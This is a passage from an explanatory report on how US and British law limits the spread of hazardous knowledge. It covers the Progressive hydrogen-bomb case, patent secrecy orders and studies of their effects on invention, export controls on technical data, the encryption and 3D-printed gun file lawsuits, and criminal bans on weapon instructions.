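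The magazine answered that the country was not at war and that the predicted harm was conjecture. It argued that the statute banned "communicating" Restricted Data but never mentioned publishing, so Congress had not clearly authorized a ban on the press. It also objected that the definition covered all information on the subject, regardless of its origin or how widely it was known, and gave citizens no fair way to learn what the government had declassified. Its lawyers cited a 1945 appeal decision to support the claim that public facts stay public when somebody combines them. That decision favoured a man who had compiled reports on American aircraft production for Germany from magazines, catalogues and conversations. A 1975 ruling supported the other side, holding that a leak does not put classified information in the public domain, because readers know that rumours may be wrong.

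The government's strongest point was that publication is permanent, but its case was weak on how likely the harm was. On Warren's own account, the article could "possibly" help some country, which would then need years and a large industry to build the weapon, so any damage was far from immediate. If the possibility of nuclear war outweighs free speech, with no estimate of how likely it is, the same argument would justify banning almost any writing about nuclear weapons. But Stewart's test, read strictly, can never be met by a weapon design, however dangerous, because somebody always has to build the weapon first. Most hazardous technical knowledge threatens harm that is enormous, slow and uncertain, and no higher court has said how to handle harm of that kind.

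### Private discoveries that became secret

Morland had reconstructed a secret that the government already held. When a private inventor creates something new, the government's claim is harder to justify because it never held the secret. The government has made such claims several times, and the companies involved have generally cooperated.

In the mid-to-late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, and all four did. In 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan research group, consulted the commission about its plan to use lasers to heat fuel pellets until they underwent fusion. The work might also have been useful to weapon designers, so the commission again regarded a private company's data as born classified. Under a 1972 public notice, "any person" working on isotope separation, the basis of uranium enrichment, was to contact the commission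 once a process had been demonstrated.

Since 1998, an Energy Department regulation has required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make personally, and in writing, any decision to treat privately generated information as Restricted Data. According to Quist, the department first used the rule on 26 June 2001, for parts of SILEX, an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers.

Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, called SILEX the only such case but later corrected itself. The director of the department's classification office knew of at least one other, involving a different laser method of enrichment. A former director recalled that the department's predecessor agencies had treated some of KMS's fusion technology as classified long before SILEX. Neither official offered a full list, and there may not be one. Nobody outside the government can say how many private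 discoveries have become secret, because the owners can't describe them.

The 1998 rule fits badly with the old doctrine that Restricted Data is secret from birth, because under that doctrine the Secretary has nothing to decide. In practice, the rule gives inventors a named official who has to sign the decision, which the Atomic Energy Act never did. The same regulation directs officials not to classify information if they have significant doubt about the need, and Quist questions whether the Act allows them that discretion.

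British law is narrower for most subjects. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds government employees and contractors, and people who receive information they leak. It does not cover someone who works out a weapon design alone. Nuclear technology is an exception in Britain too. The Atomic Energy Act 1946 made it an offence for anyone to pass on information about atomic energy plants and their processes without a minister's consent, though not if the information had lawfully become public. A 2001 statute also lets ministers ban the disclosure of uranium enrichment technology.

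Representative Paul McCloskey introduced a bill to add a similar exception to American law. It would have exempted lawfully published data and anything derived from it, and punished private citizens only if they specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Energy Department opposed any major overhaul, arguing that the spread of nuclear weapons and the threat of terrorism made the born secret doctrine as vital as ever. The House Committee on Government Operations withheld judgment on Restricted Data because court papers from the Progressive case had not arrived in time, so the sharpest criticism in its report comes from witnesses and McCloskey's additional views. The definition of Restricted Data still contains no exception for public information.

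### How the system fails

A law that makes everything secret by default leaves officials with far more to review than they can handle. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents in 1947 and took more than a year to release any substantial amount. Civilian reactor research suffered for longer. In 1957 a patent lawyer told Congress that outsiders didn't dare publish anything on the subject unless they knew it was stale. An expert panel had already recommended limiting default secrecy to weapons.

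Ordinary classification has the same weakness. By 1970 a defence contractor had accumulated 27,000 pounds of scrap radar-absorbing tiles made of classified material. Destroying the tiles stockpiled at various sites would have cost the Air Force around $650,000, and the molten metal would have stuck to the furnace walls and made the furnace classified too. The Air Force declassified the tiles instead. When President Obama signed the current order, agencies were using more than two thousand classification guides, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which expected a proper review to remove many obsolete rules. The panel that hears final appeals for declassification had over 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and ISOO, the oversight office, says more than half were there because an agency had missed its deadline.

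Censorship has also backfired, as Bostrom warned it could. American physicists agreed in April 1940 to stop publishing work that might help Germany build a bomb. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading fission researchers no longer appeared in foreign journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a weapon. The Soviet bomb project had a director by October. The Soviets had other sources of information, so Flyorov's letter may not have been decisive.

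In the *Progressive* case, the government repeated the mistake in public. Officials normally refuse to say whether an article about weapon design is accurate, but to win the injunction they had to argue that Morland's was. The Secretary of Defense stated in an affidavit, which the government left public, that the article "describes correctly, in general, the basic principles" of the hydrogen bomb. Physicists at two national laboratories complained that this was a serious breach of security. Before the lawsuit, the article was one writer's guess, which a foreign weapons laboratory would have had to test. Any court case over a technical secret has this problem unless the government keeps its evidence secret, and then the defendants may be unable to answer it. When *The Progressive* asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, his reply was classified, and the defendants were not allowed to read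 it.

McCloskey counted nine people, six of them government employees, who had written something they believed was based on public information, only for the Energy Department to classify it. The six employees thought the department was using classification for political purposes. The department kept the Argonne scientists' letter classified for months after newspapers had printed it, and released it the day before a congressional hearing on the case. Under Executive Order 13526, too, a leak does not automatically declassify anything. This is sensible, since otherwise any leaker could declassify a document, but it means that officials keep guarding some information that anyone can read in a newspaper, which further damages the system's credibility with its own staff.

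At the March 1980 hearing, an Energy Department official maintained that the Atomic Energy Act had worked. McCloskey asked whether the threat of using the law had become more useful to the department than the law itself. The department's deputy general counsel replied that this "may very well be true". That kind of threat works best on people with clearances and careers to lose, such as the Argonne scientists, and it had not stopped Charles Hansen.

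## Using patents and other intellectual property to limit spread

The classification rules mostly do not apply to a private inventor whose work has nothing to do with atomic energy, at least until the inventor applies for a patent. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, normally for 20 years from the filing date. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the description. Patenting a hazardous invention is therefore a poor way to limit its spread, because anyone can read the instructions and the exclusive right restrains only people who obey the law.

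Governments have stopped some patent applications from being published because they worried about what the filings would reveal. The United States does this through secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Patent filings may be less revealing than *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) suggests when it calls them the world's largest open-source intelligence database. Legal scholars cited in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) point out that attorneys draft patents to reveal as little as possible, and that much of what patents contain is available elsewhere.

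### How a secrecy order works

The US patent office screens every application. *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (USPTO, 1991) says that staff work mainly from a list of sensitive technologies supplied by the defence agencies, along with the export control lists. The current criteria are not public, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Older criteria covered much more than weapons. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) cites a 1971 document in which officials considered restrictions on solar photovoltaic generators, computer-aided design and the rapid production of photographic prints.

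If disclosure "might be detrimental" to national security, the patent office shows the application to the agencies concerned, such as the Navy, the Energy Department or the National Security Agency (NSA). If an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. If a government agency owns the invention, that agency does the review itself.

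Orders come in three types, which differ greatly in severity. The counts below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's statistics.

| Type | Used for | Effect | New in fiscal 2023 | New in fiscal 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unclassified inventions under export control | Owner may disclose for legitimate business purposes, within export rules | 84 | 145 |
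| 2 | Classified or classifiable inventions whose owner has a security agreement with the Pentagon | Owner must handle the application like any other classified document | 8 | 103 |
| 3 | Everything else, including orders from civilian agencies | Owner may disclose nothing without permission | 33 | 108 |

A type 1 order imposes little secrecy, since an owner who complies with export law has complied with the order. A type 3 order is the harshest for a private inventor. It covers inventions that officials would classify if the government had a property interest in them, so the Act partly covers private inventions that Executive Order 13526 does not.

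An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. The one-year limit had no effect in the Act's first decades, because President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept orders in force without renewal until 1979. It has little effect now either. From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, agencies lifted 81 orders in total, out of about 6,000 in force at any time, and in 2021 they lifted none.

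Examiners keep working on an application under a secrecy order until it is ready for approval, but the patent office can't grant the patent while the order is in force. The owner can petition for the order's removal, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for decision. The owner can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that the office will receive five petitions for removal a year, plus 20 asking to disclose an invention or modify an order. The number may be low because most owners are military contractors with nobody else to sell to, or because owners think a petition is hopeless. The office keeps the files in a locked vault and, according to USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), doesn't accept electronic filing for them.

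The Act also stops inventors from avoiding American screening by filing abroad first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States, whatever their citizenship, needs a licence to file abroad. *The Invention Secrecy Act* (Locke, 2019) explains that most applicants receive this licence with their filing receipt, and that they may file abroad without one if the patent office does nothing for six months after they file at home. Breaking the rule can invalidate the American patent, as happened to Beckman Instruments in 1964. The company then asked for a retroactive licence, which is available for honest mistakes, but the office decided that the omission wasn't a mistake because the company had argued in court that it didn't need a licence. Violating a secrecy order is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

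An invention's owner can claim compensation for the harm a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the owner and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. Losses are hard to prove because an invention that never reached the market has no sales record, and courts don't award speculative damages. In May 2014, two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, sued the Air Force over a secrecy order. They settled for $63,000 in December 2015, according to court papers collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

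Britain's system is similar but has a wider test. Under the Patents Act 1977, officials can restrict an invention if publication might harm national security or "the safety of the public", so the Act could in principle cover a pathogen method of no military interest. Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish* describes automated screening of every application against secret keywords and performance thresholds within days of filing. Withdrawing the application does not lift a restriction.

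In both countries, a secrecy order depends on someone applying for a patent. Screeners don't see research that a scientist publishes without applying for one, or an AI system's invention that nobody tries to patent. American law also lets inventors publish up to a year before they file, and by then a secrecy order would be too late.

### Orders on private inventors

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. Agencies had imposed 356 new ones that year, compared with 125 the year before. The Navy asked for 168 of the new orders, the Air Force for 113, and the Energy Department for one.

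The patent office's table on the Federation's site ends at fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025, *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026), gives a total of 6,543 secrecy orders in effect. If that second-hand figure is right, the net rise was only 72, compared with 316 in 2024, so the jump in 2024 may have been a one-off. Orders are rare in any case. Gross found 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000, and Hansen had never dealt with one in more than 25 years of practice.

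The most controversial orders are the "John Doe" orders, which agencies impose on inventors who are neither government employees nor contractors. There were 53 in fiscal 2007, 43 in 2018 and 25 in 2023. The official count for 2024 is zero, which is odd because agencies issued 102 type 3 orders through the Pentagon that year, and type 3 orders are for inventions that the government doesn't own. Contractors may have owned all of those inventions, which would explain the zero. Hansen reports 18 John Doe orders for 2025.

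George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received the best-known order of this kind. In October 1977 the university applied, through a foundation, for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the patent office wrote that disclosing the device's principles to anyone but federal agents could mean two years in prison. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the letter gave no reasons, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received an order on a cheap voice scrambler they had planned to sell. Both cases caused an outcry in the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October, and the wider dispute led to a voluntary system for reviewing cryptography papers.

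These two orders ended within months because the inventors and their supporters protested. Most owners of secret inventions don't have a university's support, and the public can't judge whether their orders are any better justified.

A John Doe order is a prior restraint on a private person's speech, and no judge approves it beforehand. The Federation of American Scientists' *invention secrecy up slightly* (2007) called such orders a "constitutional anomaly" that nobody had yet challenged successfully in court. The government could argue that a patent is a benefit and that anyone who applies for one must accept the conditions. That is a decent argument for withholding the patent, but a weaker one for forbidding the inventor to discuss the invention at all, since an inventor who never applied would be free to do so.

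### What wartime secrecy did to invention

The patent office made its widest use of secrecy orders during the Second World War, when it issued about 11,200 of them, on roughly one application in 25. They covered subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Four agencies reviewed each application. Any one of them could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. On 30 November 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the orders. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

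Gross used this mass cancellation to study the effects of secrecy. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret much longer. He compared each secret patent with others of the same technical class and filing year, and looked at whether the gap between them changed with the length of secrecy. The length varied because the orders nearly all ended together, so an application from 1940 had been secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the important inventions, which later patents cited more often.

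After the war, firms patented less in fields where their applications had been made secret. A firm whose wartime applications in a field had all been made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none made secret, and still about 25 points less likely in 1956–60. Among firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the drop in 1946–50 was 67 points. Firms with government research contracts showed no clear effect, presumably because they had a customer who was allowed to know about the invention. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped patenting. Gross thinks it is more likely that research actually fell, because large firms can switch to trade secrecy more easily, yet they reacted less.

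Follow-on work suffered too, but only for inventions by firms outside the wartime research programme. Among these firms' secret patents, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at all than those filed in 1940, which had been secret far longer. The difference came from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but that later inventors did not forget the originals. The technical classes with the most secrecy orders also grew quickly both before and after the war, so the damage to invention as a whole may have been limited.

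To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, he searched five editions of the catalogue of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogue. Almost no terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. The evidence covers only one company in one industry, but it fits what the orders required.

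Gross also tested whether the inventions stayed secret. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945, nearly 100 of them from secret patents, and tracked their use in the text of other patents and in the Google Books collection from 1935 to 1955. The words from secret patents did not start spreading during the war, as they should have if the secrets had leaked into print. Their use jumped in 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. In Google Books, the use of words from applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret did not jump that year.

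This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view. It doesn't isolate the effect of the orders, because ordinary military classification covered much of the same technology and also loosened at the end of the war. It also doesn't rule out espionage, because a foreign agent could have copied a radar patent application without leaving any trace in Google Books.

### Lost inventions in peacetime

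De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied more recent orders, on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a secret patent while it is secret, so they looked instead at new citations to the older patents on which each secret invention had built. If a secret invention would normally have led to others in the same line, keeping it secret should reduce new citations to those older patents.

They matched each older patent that a secret invention had built on with similar patents whose follow-on inventions had stayed public. The matches had the same technical class, filing year and number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. The main analysis included only secrecy orders lasting more than three years, which left 505 older patents and 1,244 matches.

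While the order was in force, the older patents that secret inventions built on received an average of 1.35 fewer citations than matched patents. The reported reduction of 41% is relative to the whole sample's average of 3.31 citations. Relative to the matched patents alone, which averaged 3.72, the reduction is about 36%. The reported loss rises to 45% when citations are counted up to five years after the secret patent's publication, so the missing work did not reappear once the order ended. A statistical model better suited to counts gives smaller losses of 29% and 33%.

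Several checks support the result. Orders that lasted less than a year had no effect, as expected, because the office then published applications only when it granted them, and examination took about two years. Inventions under secrecy orders also had fewer patents with similar text, a measure that doesn't rely on citations. Citations also fell among organizations without defence contracts, which makes it less likely that defence firms had merely stopped filing in sensitive fields. The matching can't rule out every hidden difference between inventions that the military wanted to hide and those it didn't. But two studies with different methods, covering different decades, both found that secrecy reduced follow-on work.

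In 2012, the patent office asked whether it should extend secrecy orders to protect "economic security". Companies and lawyers' groups both warned that wider secrecy would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system.

Neither study provides much evidence about hostile users. A foreign weapons laboratory or a terrorist group doesn't apply for American patents and list its sources, so its work never enters the citation data. If secrecy slows honest inventors by a third, it may slow hostile ones as well, but a state with spies or a strong research programme might lose very little. Citation data also don't distinguish harmful follow-on work from useful work, and some of the missing inventions may be ones the orders were meant to prevent. Both samples also leave out inventions that are still secret, which probably include the most dangerous.

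### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright is even less useful for hiding a method, because it protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. The US Supreme Court settled this in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a dispute over a book that taught a new system of bookkeeping. The author's copyright stopped others from copying the book, but anyone could use the system. The Copyright Act now expressly excludes any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation" from protection. The copyright owner of a hazardous paper could demand that a website remove a copy, but couldn't use copyright to stop a reader from explaining the method in new words. The US government can't even demand the removal of reports written by its own employees on copyright grounds, because those works have no copyright in the United States.

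Trade secret law protects ideas that have commercial value because they are secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. It targets theft, bribery and broken promises of secrecy. An employee who takes a process to a competitor may face an injunction, damages or prison. This matters for hazardous knowledge because the employee may also take tacit skill that documents lack.

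However, trade secret law does not restrict anyone who makes the same discovery independently. It also usually permits reverse engineering, or buying a product and working out how it was made, unless the buyer has agreed not to. Once the secret is public, people who had no part in the leak can generally use it. The owner also decides who may have the secret, so trade secret law does not stop a company from selling a dangerous process to any customer or publishing it.

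### Refusing patents and restricting licences

The state can also refuse to grant a patent. The Atomic Energy Act bars patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons, though the inventor can ask the government for an award instead. The Act requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing atomic energy or special nuclear material to report it to the Energy Department within 180 days, unless they have described it in a patent application by then.

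Other countries may refuse patents on wider grounds. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, lets members refuse to patent an invention when preventing its commercial use is necessary to protect public order or morality, including human life and health. Refusing a patent removes a financial reward, which may discourage some research. But it is a poor way to keep an invention secret, because most patent offices publish applications after 18 months, often before an examiner has ruled on them. A refusal can therefore leave the method in print with no patent owner to object to its use.

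A patent owner can set conditions when licensing the patent to others. In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its patents on CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, to the seed company Monsanto. The licence barred Monsanto from using the technique to make sterile seeds or gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through a wild population by passing to nearly all offspring.

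Conditions like these can work on a company with products to sell and a reputation to protect, and they do not require new legislation. But they last only as long as the patent and apply only in countries that granted it. The patent owner also has to discover violations and pay to sue. Owners of rival patents can undermine the conditions by offering looser terms, as the University of California could with its competing CRISPR patents. Someone planning to release a gene drive in secret would have no reason to ask for a licence, and could learn how CRISPR works from the Broad Institute's patents.

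## Export controls and criminal bans on technical instructions

A secrecy order affects only inventors who apply for patents, but export controls apply to anyone who passes controlled knowledge to a foreigner, even if the government has never heard of the work. Some criminal laws go further and punish people for giving dangerous instructions to fellow citizens, or for keeping a copy.

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods. Under both sets of rules, sending someone information about a listed item can require a licence, just as sending the item can.

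### How export law reaches knowledge

The ITAR define "technical data" as the information needed to design, make, operate or repair a military item (eCFR, *Technical data*). The term also includes information covered by an invention secrecy order (CustomsMobile's copy of the rule). The EAR use "technology" for similar information about dual-use goods.

US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country of citizenship, known as a "deemed export," as Caltech's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. Releases to permanent residents are exempt. A conversation can count as a release, and so can letting a visitor inspect a machine, according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*.

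The best-known academic case involves John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee who worked on an Air Force project to develop plasma devices for drones. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the project's technical data. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he was sentenced to four years in prison.

No list can name everything that might help a weapons programme, so the EAR also contain catch-all rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that since the early 1990s these rules have banned the export of any American goods, software or technology, listed or not, if the exporter knows it will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters count as knowing if they think this is highly probable or deliberately avoid finding out. BIS can also warn an exporter about a particular deal, which then needs a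 licence.

Another catch-all rule restricts people instead of items. American citizens, residents and companies may not support such weapons programmes anywhere in the world, even if they use only published research. A chemist may publish a paper but may not help a foreign weapons laboratory apply it. This export rule comes closest to controlling tacit knowledge, since a laboratory that already has the paper would want the chemist mainly for skills the paper doesn't convey.

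Much of the help an expert gives is speech, so the rule could raise a First Amendment problem, although CSET argues that it doesn't because it controls an activity, not information. The courts would probably still accept a ban on coaching a weapons laboratory. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a comparable ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as using international law.

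Export law generally doesn't apply when one American teaches another inside the United States, so it can't stop a domestic terrorist from learning hazardous knowledge from a fellow citizen.

### What scientists can still share

Read literally, these definitions would cover much of science and engineering, but exclusions remove most of it. The ITAR exclude general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and information in the public domain, such as anything on sale in bookshops. The EAR exclude published information, ordinary teaching and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* state that such research qualifies for the exclusion even if no journal ever accepts it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, researchers can also send an unpublished draft to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers.

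The ITAR are stricter about fundamental research, exempting it only at accredited American universities, as the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* notes. A university loses the exemption if it accepts restrictions on publishing the results.

Here is an invented example of how a researcher might check. A materials scientist at an American university has a grant to study why a heat-resistant coating cracks. One of the doctoral students is a Chinese citizen, and a company has lent the group confidential data on how it makes the coating. The scientist would ask:

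1. Which rules apply? If the coating is specifically military it probably falls under the ITAR, and otherwise under the EAR.
2. Is the information already public? The student can read any textbook or published paper on coatings.
3. Can the group publish its results freely? A sponsor may check the draft for its own trade secrets, but if it can veto the paper, the results may lose their exemption.
4. What information does the group need to do the work? The company's data is not a result of the research, so the exemption doesn't cover it.
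5. Is the group sharing anything besides results? The University of Mississippi warns that controlled equipment, and training in the use of military items, can need a licence even when the contract leaves publication free.
6. Does anyone involved have links to a weapons programme or an embargoed country? If so, the catch-all rules or sanctions may apply even to published material.

If the coating falls under the EAR, the contract doesn't restrict publication and there are no worrying links, the student can run the experiments and co-write the paper, but may need a licence to read the company's file.

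Only the last question concerns how someone might misuse the work, and none concerns how dangerous the results are. Under the EAR, a company may need a licence to show a hazardous process to one foreign customer, while a university can usually publish an equally hazardous finding online. This follows from NSDD-189, under which the government is supposed to classify fundamental research if it wants to control it. Export law therefore does little to stop a well-meaning scientist from publishing something dangerous.

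### The European rules

Many countries take their dual-use lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states have coordinated their export controls since 1996. The arrangement covers "intangible" transfers of know-how as well as goods. It exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. China is not a member, and changes require consensus, which Russia often blocks, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

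The European Union's dual-use regulation (2021/821) contains the same three exemptions and applies directly in every member state. Emailing controlled technology to someone outside the EU counts as an export. The regulation has no general rule on deemed exports, but it can require authorization for technical help to visitors from abroad if the authorities have warned that the help may serve a weapons programme. The regulation also has a catch-all rule for unlisted items.

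European scientists with unpublished results have less protection than American ones. The European exemption for "basic scientific research" covers only work that aims mainly at understanding fundamental principles, while the American exclusion also covers applied research. A separate European exemption covers technology in the public domain, but only once it is available without restriction, so it doesn't clearly cover a manuscript awaiting publication. These limits allowed the Dutch government to require an export licence for a bird flu paper in 2012.

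### Encryption software

Computer code is an awkward case for export law because people can read it and computers can run it. The United States classed encryption software as a munition for decades, along with tanks and missiles. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program with a paper about it. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence.

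Bernstein sued, and a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read; a computer runs a translation called object code. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, but only about encryption source code, because cryptographers use it to explain and test their ideas.

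People often cite this case as proof that code is speech, but it has little legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. This history appears in a 2026 opinion of the Third Circuit, another appeals court, which is attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026).

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the export rules were justified.

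Officials had told Junger that he could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence to export the electronic version. The distinction made some sense because a file is more convenient, but anyone abroad could scan the book, as volunteers in Europe did with printed copies of PGP, a popular encryption program.

President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in 1996. In January 2000, before the Sixth Circuit ruled, the government dropped most of the remaining restrictions on retail and open-source encryption. The lawsuits added pressure, but commercial interests probably mattered more, because online shops and banks needed strong encryption and American companies had to sell weakened versions of their products abroad. Some published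 encryption software is still subject to the EAR unless its source code meets certain conditions.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group co-founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for the first working handgun that was fully 3D-printable. Within days, the State Department ordered the group to remove them, on the grounds that the files were technical data and that posting them on the open internet was an export. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (von Sohsten, 2026) traces the lawsuits that followed.

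Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let it repost the files while the case continued, because nobody could recall them once they were out. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. A dissenting judge objected that the government was blocking lawful, unclassified information merely by invoking national security. The government settled in 2018, and a State Department spokesman later confirmed that its lawyers had expected to lose on First Amendment grounds.

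Since 2020, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have covered most gun technology. Publishing technology, such as a written description of a gun, normally frees it from the EAR, but gun files posted online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine remain controlled.

New Jersey passed its own law in 2018, which makes it a crime to send anyone in the state except licensed manufacturers digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or its parts. A 2022 amendment raised the offence from the third degree to the second, as Josh C notes in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026.

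The Third Circuit rejected the claim that all code is speech. It observed that robbing a bank could teach others how to do it, but nobody has a constitutional right to rob one. It said courts should consider the kind of code involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. Code that only makes a machine work gets no First Amendment protection.

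The court never applied this test to the gun files. Defense Distributed's complaint listed many types of file, including plain text about gun laws, without explaining what each one did, and the company had turned down a chance to add the details. No federal court has made a final ruling on whether the First Amendment protects these files. The company petitioned the Supreme Court in August. The justices asked New Jersey to respond, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The justices have not said whether they will take the case.

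States have legislated without waiting for an answer. In January 2026 New Jersey also made it a crime to possess files for making guns. The Senate's version of the bill, New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3894* (2024), required intent to make a gun. New York now bans knowingly giving gun-making code to anyone who lacks both a gunsmith's licence and a federal one. New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026) makes an exception if the sender reasonably believes the recipient won't misuse the code. Colorado's legislature dropped a similar ban after the governor threatened a veto, and instead banned printing the guns, according to The Firearm Blog's *Colorado Governor Signs Ban on 3D-Printed Firearms Into Law*.

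A machine can use the design knowledge in an encryption program or a gun file even if the person running the machine doesn't understand it. This gives the government a better reason to control the file than the idea behind it, but doesn't make the file any easier to contain.

### Crimes of teaching and possession

The main American law on dangerous instructions is 18 USC 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999. It covers teaching people how to make or use explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. To convict, prosecutors must prove that the defendant either intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence or gave it to a particular person knowing that this person planned such a crime. The Justice Department had advised Congress in 1997 to include an intent or knowledge requirement so that courts would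 uphold the law. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

In the civil case *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment did not bar a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. A man who had followed the manual murdered two women and a child in Maryland in 1993, and their relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin was so confident of its First Amendment defence that it conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that it had intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book. It settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

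British law goes further, making it an offence under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 to collect or possess information "likely to be useful" to a terrorist. Since 2019, viewing such information online has also been an offence. Prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant planned or supported terrorism. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, narrowed the offence to material that by its nature calls for an explanation, so a London street map doesn't count even though a bomber might find one useful. The defendant must also know what kind of material it is.

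A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 this has explicitly included journalism and academic research. Once a defendant offers some evidence of an excuse, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

| Law or case | Conduct | State of mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 842(p) | Teaching or distributing weapon instructions | Intends them for a violent federal crime, or knows the recipient does |
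| *Rice v. Paladin* (civil) | Publishing instructions that helped a murderer | Intends to help criminals, which Paladin conceded |
| Section 58 | Collecting, possessing or viewing information useful to terrorists | Knows what the material is and has no reasonable excuse |
| New Jersey, 2018 | Sending printable gun files to an unlicensed person | No intent that anyone make a gun |
| New York, 2026 | Giving gun-making code to an unlicensed person | Knows what they are doing and has no reasonable belief that the recipient won't misuse it |

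Section 842(p) is easy to defend because it punishes people who deliberately help with violence. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to a scientist who publishes a dangerous method in good faith, or to a website owner who doesn't care how readers use it. Section 58, by contrast, can apply to ordinary readers, including those who are merely curious.

### The free-speech objection

Critics object that these laws punish people for sharing or holding true information before anyone is harmed. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects even urging people to break the law, unless the speaker is trying to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. If a speaker may urge a crime in general terms, it seems odd to punish a writer who only describes how to commit one.

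The Fourth Circuit reasoned in *Rice* that detailed instructions are a form of help, and that criminal law has always punished people who help with crimes, even if they help only with words. This reasoning is convincing when the writer wants the crime to happen, but much less so for a chemistry textbook, which may contain some of the same facts and help the same criminal.

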